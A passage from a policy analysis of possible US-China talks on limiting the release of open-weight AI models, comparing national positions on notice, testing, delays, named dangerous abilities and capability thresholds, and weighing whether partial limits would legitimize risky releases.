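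On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing. It was still a change from September, when he had written, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" But also on 20 November, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said American companies had to keep their lead over them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

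Neither the US nor China has said that open weights are on the agenda. The best evidence that they might be is an American media report, which Loke and Casper call unconfirmed, that the leaders planned in May to discuss misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. Loke and Casper want to make open weights an early subject of talks, because both countries value them and anyone can check them. MacCarthy and Schonander would discuss how to secure open models but would not press China to restrict them. They expect Beijing to see such pressure as a covert attempt to hold back its industry, and would leave red lines and release restrictions until the two sides trust each other more. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is more sceptical. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he predicts that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith and recommends narrow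 talks combined with maximum pressure through export controls.

MacCarthy and Schonander are probably right about a general discussion of open models. But they wrote in July, before China drafted its own ban on exporting malicious-code technology. American negotiators could now ask how Beijing defines that category, a question that would be harder to mistake for an attempt to close Chinese models.

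### Whether parallel rules could become one

China's draft prohibition on exporting hacking tools, the EU's duties for the most capable models, and the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI place on their own strongest models all reflect concern about hacking. But only the EU's duties clearly cover a general-purpose model whose weights a company wants to publish, and they let the company decide whether to publish them.

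Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests that the United States and China take "parallel" actions, each for its own reasons and without making them conditional on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments could similarly state that they would not let their companies publish a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. For this to have practical effect, they would need a shared description of those abilities, tests that each could repeat, and a promise to give notice before loosening their own rules. Either could still withdraw at any time. The United States would also need to adopt a domestic rule, since it has none for open models.

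Such a statement would have to differ from most of what the two governments do now, which is limit each other's access. Anthropic's programme for defenders has grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. The American order of June shut out all foreigners. China's commerce ministry has in turn discussed limiting foreign access to Chinese models. A state benefits from limiting access even if its rival does nothing, so it doesn't need an agreement to do so, and the rival tends to respond with its own restriction. Tsinghua CISS, Xiao's research centre, fears that such a cycle could undermine the talks. It cites a report in a Chinese government database of a backdoor vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba stopped using Claude internally.

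A rule against all release restrains a state's own companies and is worth having only if its rivals adopt it too. It also leaves rival governments free to build whatever they can. By contrast, rival states both gain from denying access to criminals and terrorists, and neither gains at the other's expense. Bessent named non-state actors as the concern in May, and the Chinese commerce ministry used the same term in October to justify its prohibition on malicious code. That common aim is the most promising basis for a shared rule. But in September both governments signed the Carolina Principles, an agreement among G20 members that discourages AI-specific rules, so each would have to explain an exception.

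### Where each government stands

No government has taken a public position on any of the five limits as an international rule for open weights. In the table, "stated" means a government has backed something very similar in law or in an official speech, and "inferred" means its conduct or other commitments suggest support. A "yes" means the government might agree in principle, on acceptable terms.

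| State | Notice | Testing | Fixed delay | Named abilities | Threshold above today's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Inferred yes: exporters must already register | Inferred yes, with Chinese testers: its scholars seek exchanges, but its draft guards methods | Unknown | Inferred yes: its draft prohibits exporting malicious-code tools | Inferred yes: it has let its companies publish every model now available, and this would block none of them |
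| United States | Inferred yes: it proposed notices of incidents | Stated yes to sharing methods; inferred no to compulsory tests, because its framework reportedly exempts open models | Inferred no: it leaves release decisions to developers | Inferred yes: Bessent wants to keep powerful models from non-state actors | Inferred no: it rescinded its own threshold for weights in November |
| France | Stated yes, in EU law | Stated yes, in EU law | Unknown: Mistral chose its own delay | Inferred yes: Macron wants the most advanced models kept from people who threaten cybersecurity | Inferred yes, if high: it wants Mistral to keep growing |
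| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Unknown | Inferred yes for the UAE: a state institute promised at Seoul to hold its models to risk limits | Unknown | Inferred yes: both joined the Seoul statement on severe risks | Inferred yes: neither has a model near it |
| India | Unknown | Inferred no to compulsory tests: its guidelines advise against mandatory approvals | Unknown | Inferred yes, with access: it asked to join Anthropic's programme | Inferred yes: its own models are far below it |
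| Countries that adapt open models | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred yes, with access: BRICS leaders want AI that resists misuse but no barriers to its development | Unknown: it would eventually exclude the bases they need |

The evidence for these inferences is strongest on China's conduct. Besides the open releases that Webster cites, the heads of Chinese AI companies said at the Shanghai conference in July that they were under no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. The American entry on named abilities is weaker because it rests mostly on what one official said in May. It would be stronger if the administration had applied the same concern to open weights, but its testing framework seems to do the opposite.

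Countries that adapt open models would judge any of these limits by who controlled it. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, warned the Security Council in September that measures taken "in the name of safety" must not become a way to deny technology. Cai likewise warns against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models in general. A list of named abilities would be easier to defend against these objections than a delay or a computing threshold, because a ministry that wants a translation model does not need the listed abilities.

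### Whether partial limits would legitimize dangerous releases

Some supporters of a ban may think partial limits are worse than none. A government that requires ten days' notice of a release has in effect accepted it. A company whose model passes a weak test can cite the result when something goes wrong, and a high threshold implies that models below it are acceptable. In Transformer, Alex Petropoulos and two colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, write that without substantial progress on safety, each new open-weight model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". They don't argue that partial limits make releases seem acceptable, but if each release is such an experiment, requiring only advance notice would change little.

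The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 shows that the worry is reasonable. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The two superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the arms race continued.

Partial limits on releasing weights could work as well as a ban only if they addressed the harm that matters most. A prohibition on publishing models that help make biological weapons would meet that condition even if all other releases continued. A requirement only to give notice of releases would not, because it would not prevent any. But it would also do little to legitimize them, since the White House and Xi already praise open models in public and companies can defend publishing them without a treaty.

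Tests and thresholds carry the greatest danger of false approval because both divide models into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An agreement could reduce this danger by requiring states to publish what the tests did not cover and by making any threshold lapse after a year unless they renewed it. A model that was safe to publish when defenders had a year to prepare might not be safe once attackers had better tools to combine it with. Yearly renewal would make governments reconsider the threshold, but it would also give each of them a chance to leave every year.
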